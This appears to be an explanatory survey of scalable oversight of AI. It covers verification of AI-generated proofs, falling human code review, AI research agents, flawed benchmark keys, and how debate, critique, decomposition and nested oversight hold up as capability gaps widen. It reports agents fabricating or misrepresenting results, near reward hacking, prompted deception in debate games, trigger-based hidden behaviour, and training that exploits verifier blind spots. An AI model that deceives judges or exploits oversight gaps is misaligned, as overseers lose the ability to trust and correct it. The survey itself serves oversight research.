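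*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete, machine-checked Lean proof. People have to read the other 216 or so. If each took an expert two weeks, one person would need more than eight years, and few people know any one of the subjects well enough to share the work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) recounts that Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean check.

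OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. It told Retraction Watch that it had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals are a poor guide to the error rate because nobody knows how many of the other manuscripts have been read closely.

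A specialist can probably still judge a clear proof much more easily than she could find one, but she doesn't have time to judge hundreds. The advantage shrinks when a paper is unclear, because she may have to work out much of the proof herself. One senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that a journal editor would have rejected it, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Anyone outside the field has to rely on specialists or a computer to check the proof.

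Some of the most ambitious results have been easier to check than their length suggests. In October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics, with a written version of 1,147 pages and a formal version in Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result two weeks later, after checking that the statement of the Lean proof matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written version.

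The dispute is therefore about whether the statement that was proved answers the official problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official problem does not accept the weak form of existence that OpenAI's model proved unless the proof also establishes certain other properties.

A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. OpenAI's model had earlier solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper are therefore not studying the argument the computer checked.

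Without a Lean proof, a developer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the solutions are hard to judge without experts. After hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct. But one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

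The largest claim so far came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of press coverage, reports that researchers have verified the proof but doesn't detail how.

### Code that nobody comments on

Software companies have the same shortage of readers. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before anyone adds it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out in June 2025 to double its accepted pull requests per engineer by using AI.

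By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

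There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so reviewers left written comments on about two-thirds more of them, even though the share with a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number without a written comment roughly quadrupled.

Reviewers could still judge the changes they had time for. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. They were no less likely to get a human review, so the decline in human review affected other code too. He and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show that AI caused the differences, because the company may have labelled certain kinds of changes as AI-written more often.

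Other evidence suggests the decline is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, the rate of comments on pull requests with signs of AI use had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level. For other pull requests, it had fallen to 46%, even though people still formally reviewed about 80% of them. A company that counted only formal reviews would have missed most of this change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people in open-source projects closed most pull requests written with AI without explicit review, though this may be partly because many of them were for easy tasks.

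### Research without an agreed standard

Having time to read everything doesn't help readers who can't tell what is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model has learned to expect. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a further budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

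The agents did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The graders found the data and experiments poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw similar failures, and plan further tests with newer models.

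Some of the faults were easy to check. Both papers were over the page limit, and one cited 16 works where the original paper on the same question cited 52. Judging whether an experiment was worth running took much more expertise.

The agents also had AI reviewers. The main one never accepted a draft, and its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human graders. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign of a generator–verifier gap, because the reviewer recognised problems that the agents couldn't fix. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected every draft. The AI reviews also mixed fatal flaws with minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

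Human reviewers are not very consistent either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Reviewers may find it fairly easy to reject a bad paper but much harder to choose among better ones.

The original authors could judge the agents' work in days, but they had already spent months on the same questions, so their verdicts don't show that judging this research is easier than doing it. Judging could be nearly as hard as doing for a reviewer who would need the same months of preparation. The original authors also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, although they thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

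### Outcomes that arrive late or only once

People have to decide whether to adopt a company strategy or a public policy before they know the outcome, even when its goal is clear. Afterwards, it can still be hard to tell whether it worked. The company that He and colleagues studied announced its target to everyone on the same day, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the announcement from that of anything else that changed across the company at the time. They could estimate the effect of using AI tools because developers had started using them in different months, which allowed many comparisons. A national law that takes effect everywhere on one date doesn't allow such comparisons.

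The quality of the company's new code also takes time to show. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But code can work for years before a rare input makes it fail, or before someone tries to modify it and finds that nobody understands it.

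Forecasts are also hard to judge because a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Before the agents started, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely the agents were to produce a paper that earned at least a "weak accept". The median answer was 30%. Both papers failed, but this hardly shows 30% was too high. Suppose one forecaster gives each paper an independent 30% chance of success and another gives each 10%. The first would expect two failures 49% of the time, and the second 81%. It would take 12 failures in a row to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

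Researchers could run 12 such tests within a year. They can't do the same for a forecast about 2050, or for a prediction of what will happen the first time an AI system has the chance to seize power. An overseer can check the sources and arithmetic behind such a forecast, but to judge whether the probability is right, she needs much the same knowledge as the forecaster. Judging is therefore about as hard as forecasting, for experts and laypeople alike. It becomes easier once the outcome is known, but she has to act before then.

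### Claims that something is absent

A single example can show that something exists, but anyone checking a claim that something doesn't exist may have to repeat the whole search.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that he marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Confirming that a problem is unsolved requires a search of the whole literature, even though one reference is enough to show that it has been solved.

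In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the model translated all ten proofs into Lean so a computcould check that they were correct. OpenAI also claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Lean can't check that claim, and Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without properly citing them.

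One of the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues made a similar mistake. After its first attempts to build a detector failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. The researcher who graded the paper called this "a huge leap".

Claims that a program has no security flaws or that a model has no hidden goals are also of this kind. Like the spot checks described earlier, random tests can show that misbehaviour is rare, but they will miss a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase, unless one of the tests includes that phrase. Judging such a claim can therefore be harder than making it, since the claim takes only a sentence to state and checking it may never end.

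This doesn't apply to every claim of absence. The most striking result in OpenAI's October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which rules out infinitely many possibilities. Yet a computer can check the proof, and the formal statement of the result is only nine lines long. Leech and colleagues note that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check, and they think such a short statement leaves little room for tricks. Such a check is possible because mathematicians have defined exactly what a zero is, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of a hidden goal.

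### Judging how an agent behaved

When an agent works for days, the overseer may need to know how it got its result as well as whether the result is good. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the record of their calls to the model. In one run, the agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files. Five times, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it before the final draft. Someone who read only the finished papers would have missed all of this.

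Some of the agents' behavior was also easy to judge from the logs. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent. A simple program could report these facts without anyone reading the logs.

Judging whether an agent had good reasons for what it did is harder, because the reader has to work out what else it could have tried. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant *reward hacking*, which means hiding or misrepresenting results to earn a better score. But some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result came close to it. They also disagreed about whether the agents had failed because they lacked creativity, lacked judgment or were stuck on their first ideas. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have noticed expected failures more readily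 than unexpected ones.

For an expert with full logs, judging an agent's conduct is probably still easier than doing six days of research, but it is slow. Without the logs, she can judge very little. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its mathematical results. Leech and colleagues estimate that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish the ones it failed to solve. Unless OpenAI does, mathematicians can check an individual proof but can't tell how often the model produces a convincing proof that is wrong.

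### When the answer key is wrong

People also make mistakes when they write answer keys for hard tasks, even though anyone can compare an answer with a key. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, models repair real software and automated tests check whether the repairs work. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate is probably lower for the rest of the benchmark.

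Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. In June 2026 it released a new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

Errors in an answer key matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that a system's mistakes never match them. If the system is right half the time, only about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it is right 98% of the time, about 71% are. Developers who trained the system on those apparent failures would then mostly be teaching it to give wrong answers.

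The same failures can help people find the errors. OpenAI used them to narrow its audit from the benchmark's 500 problems to 138. This method misses an error in the key when the system gives the same wrong answer, because the key marks that answer as correct.

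## How the designs compare as the advantage shrinks

The table compares the seven designs. A zero gap here means the overseer finds judging the whole piece of work no easier than doing it.

| Design | What must be easier than what | Effect of random error | Effect of systematic error | What is left at a zero gap | Would the overseer notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference feedback | Judging an answer than producing it | Training needs more comparisons | Training finds the judges' blind spots and exploits them | Little that demonstrations wouldn't provide | Random errors, yes. Systematic errors, no, because approval rises |
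| Critique assistance | Confirming a reported flaw than finding it | Judges disagree about which flaws are real | Flaws the critic never reports get through | Help with any flaw she can still confirm | Not if the critic stays silent |
| Decomposition | Judging each piece and each step than judging the whole | It builds up across the pieces, so good work fails | Voting doesn't remove it, and nobody checks a missing piece | Most of the benefit, if she can handle each piece | When good work fails, yes. When a piece is missing, no |
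| Debate | Refuting a lie than defending it | It affects one claim, so training slows down | Debaters steer towards claims that judges get wrong | Most of the benefit, if she can settle the last claim | Rarely, if lies start to win |
| Weak-to-strong training | Learning the task than learning the supervisor's mistakes | Most of it drops out | The student copies any pattern it can learn | Most of the benefit, if the model already has the ability | Not without correct labels |
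| Eliciting knowledge | Finding the truth in the model than finding what people believe | More examples reduce it | The method reports human beliefs as facts | Most of the benefit, if the model represents the answer | No, because the answers stay confident and consistent |
| Redesigned tasks | Stating and checking the new task than judging the old one | Exact checks have none, and sampling tolerates some | Work that meets a wrong or incomplete standard passes | A new gap, if someone can state what the result should be | Only by testing the result some other way |

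Only preference feedback needs judging to be easier than doing on the whole task. Critique assistance, decomposition, debate and redesigned tasks can still work when judging the whole task is as hard as doing it, because the overseer may only have to judge one flaw, one piece, one last claim or one statement of the goal. If she can't judge even that, these designs no longer help.

Weak-to-strong training and knowledge elicitation rely much less on the overseer's judgment. They depend instead on what the model can easily learn or already represents. She can't observe this directly, so she is unlikely to notice when either method fails.

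### What each kind of error does to training

If developers know how often a judge errs at random, they can correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested a checker that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. One correction replaces each verdict R, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, with

(R − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2).

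An accepted answer then gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so the average reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect checker. Models trained this way on mathematics did almost as well as those trained with a perfect checker.

Uncorrected noise does more damage, but the damage usually grows gradually as noise increases. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the true reward after training was 0.821 with 5% noise, 0.678 with 15% and 0.641 with 30%. The noisy checker's scores fell faster than the true ones, so developers would have noticed a problem but overestimated it. The gradual decline depended on a safeguard that limits the size of each training update. Without that safeguard, 15% noise cut the true reward to 0.083.

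Few real judges err purely at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that models used as judges make errors that are neither uniform nor independent, because the models react to things like answer order and prompt wording.

When a checker's errors are systematic, its initial error rate is a poor guide to what training will do. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training against a checker that wrongly accepted some answers. The checker initially accepted two-thirds of the answers in every run, and the share of undeserved passes was also the same across runs. The runs differed only in what the rejected answers were like. In some runs correctness rose along with the reward, but in others it soon began to fall while the reward kept rising.

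For decomposition, it also matters whether the parts fail on the same problems. Suppose an answer has three parts, each wrong on 10% of problems, and any wrong part spoils the answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) proves limits that put the whole answer's error rate between 10%, if the errors always fall on the same problems, and 30%, if they never overlap. Independent errors give about 27%. A blind spot that all the parts share therefore does the least harm to average accuracy, even though it makes voting useless. It is still dangerous in training, because a system can learn to produce work that falls in the blind spot.

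### Chains of overseers

In some plans, people supervise a model somewhat more capable than they are. Once they trust it, it supervises the next one, and so on up to the most capable system. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight* and use their rating model to estimate when it works.

As described earlier, each model in their games has separate ratings as an overseer and as the system being overseen, and the difference between the two sides' ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning. Suppose again that both slopes are 1, so one point of general ability adds one point to either rating. Let a be the overseer's lead when the two sides are equally able, and d the capability gap between the first overseer and the final system. If a chain divides that gap into n equal steps, each overseer faces a system d/n points more able than itself. Every step has to succeed, so the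 chain works with probability

(1 / (1 + 10^((d/n − a)/400)))^n.

With one step, this is the win formula given earlier. The next table gives the result for a capability gap of 400 points.

| Number of steps | Overseer leads by 400 points at equal ability | No lead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |

With a lead of 400 points, a single overseer has an even chance of winning, because the lead cancels the capability gap. In a chain of two, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so both win 58% of the time. Adding a third step raises each overseer's chance to 82%, but the overall chance falls slightly because all three have to win. With no lead, splitting the gap into two steps raises the chance at each step from 9% to 24%, which is too little to make up for having to win twice.

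Chaining therefore helps only where judging has an advantage, and a small advantage may not be enough. At a capability gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only when the advantage is more than about 175 points. Longer chains become worthwhile as the gap grows. With an advantage of 400 points and a gap of 1,000, a single step works 3% of the time, and the best chain, which has five steps, still works only 25% of the time.

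The slopes measured in the actual games weren't 1. Using those slopes and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Their estimates for the other three games range from 9% to 14%, but random play almost never wins those games, so debate's first place is weak evidence in its favour.

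Developers would also have to repeat the process. If each chain has a 1% chance of failing and any failure is permanent, the chance of no failures falls to half after 69 chains. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and also gains more from each point of general ability than the system it oversees.

The formula is more useful than the percentages. It treats the steps as independent, but a model could inherit a blind spot from its overseer and pass it on. It also assumes that winning one game makes the next model a trustworthy overseer. A single rating for general ability also leaves out a lot. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater defending a falsehood has to construct evidence and argue consistently against its own knowledge, skills that accuracy on the questions doesn't measure.

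The models in these games also deceived only because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to act as adversaries, but couldn't retrain many of the commercial ones. Prompted behaviour may not last. In a mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, training for reward overcame a prompt telling models to behave badly, and accuracy still rose. A system that learned through training to deceive might be much harder to correct.

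### Comparing methods on one scale

Most experiments measure how often the judge is right, which makes methods hard to compare. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate the problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with a judge who provides no oversight because she believes whatever a capable model chooses to tell her. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. This judge would be more accurate than many weak judges who use an oversight method.

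Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much an AI gains by telling the truth. They run each method with the AI arguing for the right answer, run it again with the AI arguing for a wrong one, and subtract the second score from the first. A difference of zero means the AI scores equally well by lying and by telling the truth, and the maximum is 2.

| Method | Advantage of telling the truth |
|---|---|
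| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, as a simplified form of RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over the judge alone is modest, roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 85% and 81%. The low scores for consultancy are more striking, because the judge could question the consultant, yet the exchange seems to have made the judge easier to mislead. The test covered only 100 school mathematics questions and used one fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. It also involved no training, so it can't show what happens once a system learns to exploit the judge.

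Two AI systems could also try to agree rather than win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two expert models look for the main point on which they differed, examine the evidence, and then either keep their answers or switch. The questions came from difficult academic tests, and exactly one expert was right at the start. Judges that answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own were right 62.1% of the time after this exchange, 57.0% after reading two experts who didn't interact, and 49.2% after a debate. Choosing between the experts' answers at random would have given 50%.

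However, the judges did very little judging. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judges then accepted their answer almost every time, which is close to what the judge who believes everything would do. Always following the more accurate expert in each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally honest and acknowledge that they can settle on a wrong answer together. Their experiment is good evidence that cooperation can improve answers, but it doesn't test whether cooperation would expose a lie.

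*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step reward models for AI agents in commercial use. Rewarding individual steps has worked well in mathematics, where each step may have a checkable answer, but open-ended work often has no such answers.

### Widening the capability gap

As the supervised system becomes more capable, it makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges rejected wrong answers less often when a stronger model had written them. An overseer who measures her error rate on a weak system will therefore tend to be overconfident when judging a stronger one, even if nobody has trained it to mislead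 her.

A more capable judge didn't always produce better results. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers to them. But when the problems were very easy or very hard, or the answers came from a strong model, GPT-4o sometimes improved results no more than a model with seven billion parameters. All these models are weak by current standards, so this probably now happens at different levels of problem difficulty and model strength.

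The better method also depends on how strong the judge is. Jiang and colleagues varied the judge while keeping the same experts. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points with stronger ones. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from an argument between experts, while weaker ones do better when the experts have already resolved their disagreement.

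A verifier that is too weak can select answers that are less accurate than the ones it rejects. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model question another's answers and used the exchange to select the ones that seemed reliable. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning, the selected answers to the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam were 27.9 percentage points more accurate than the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Haiku 4.5 questioning, they were 7.1 points less accurate. Haiku could challenge answers only on topics it partly understood, and it accepted those it couldn't evaluate. To an overseer without the correct answers, this selection would have looked no different from a reliable one.

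### Combining methods

The designs have different weaknesses, so developers can use one to make up for another. In the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, described in the section on debate, the reward for each solution was the average of eight verdicts from the judge. Averaging reduces random error, while the critic and the word limit on critiques addressed systematic error. The judge was a smaller model, and the researchers think that using each generation of models to judge the next is a natural way to develop AI.

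Each addition has a drawback. About half of each training batch went to the critic's role, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so accuracy took longer to peak. The word limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

Other laboratories also combined methods. Anthropic's automated researchers used a scored task to improve weak-to-strong training. OpenAI used machine-checked proofs for some of its October manuscripts and human readers for the rest, so neither method made up for the other's weakness.

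A critic is useful in such combinations partly because it can keep judges from accepting wrong answers. Where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. This matters in training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the system a mistake, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing two things before using a critic: whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. The first test requires a sample of similar work with known answers.
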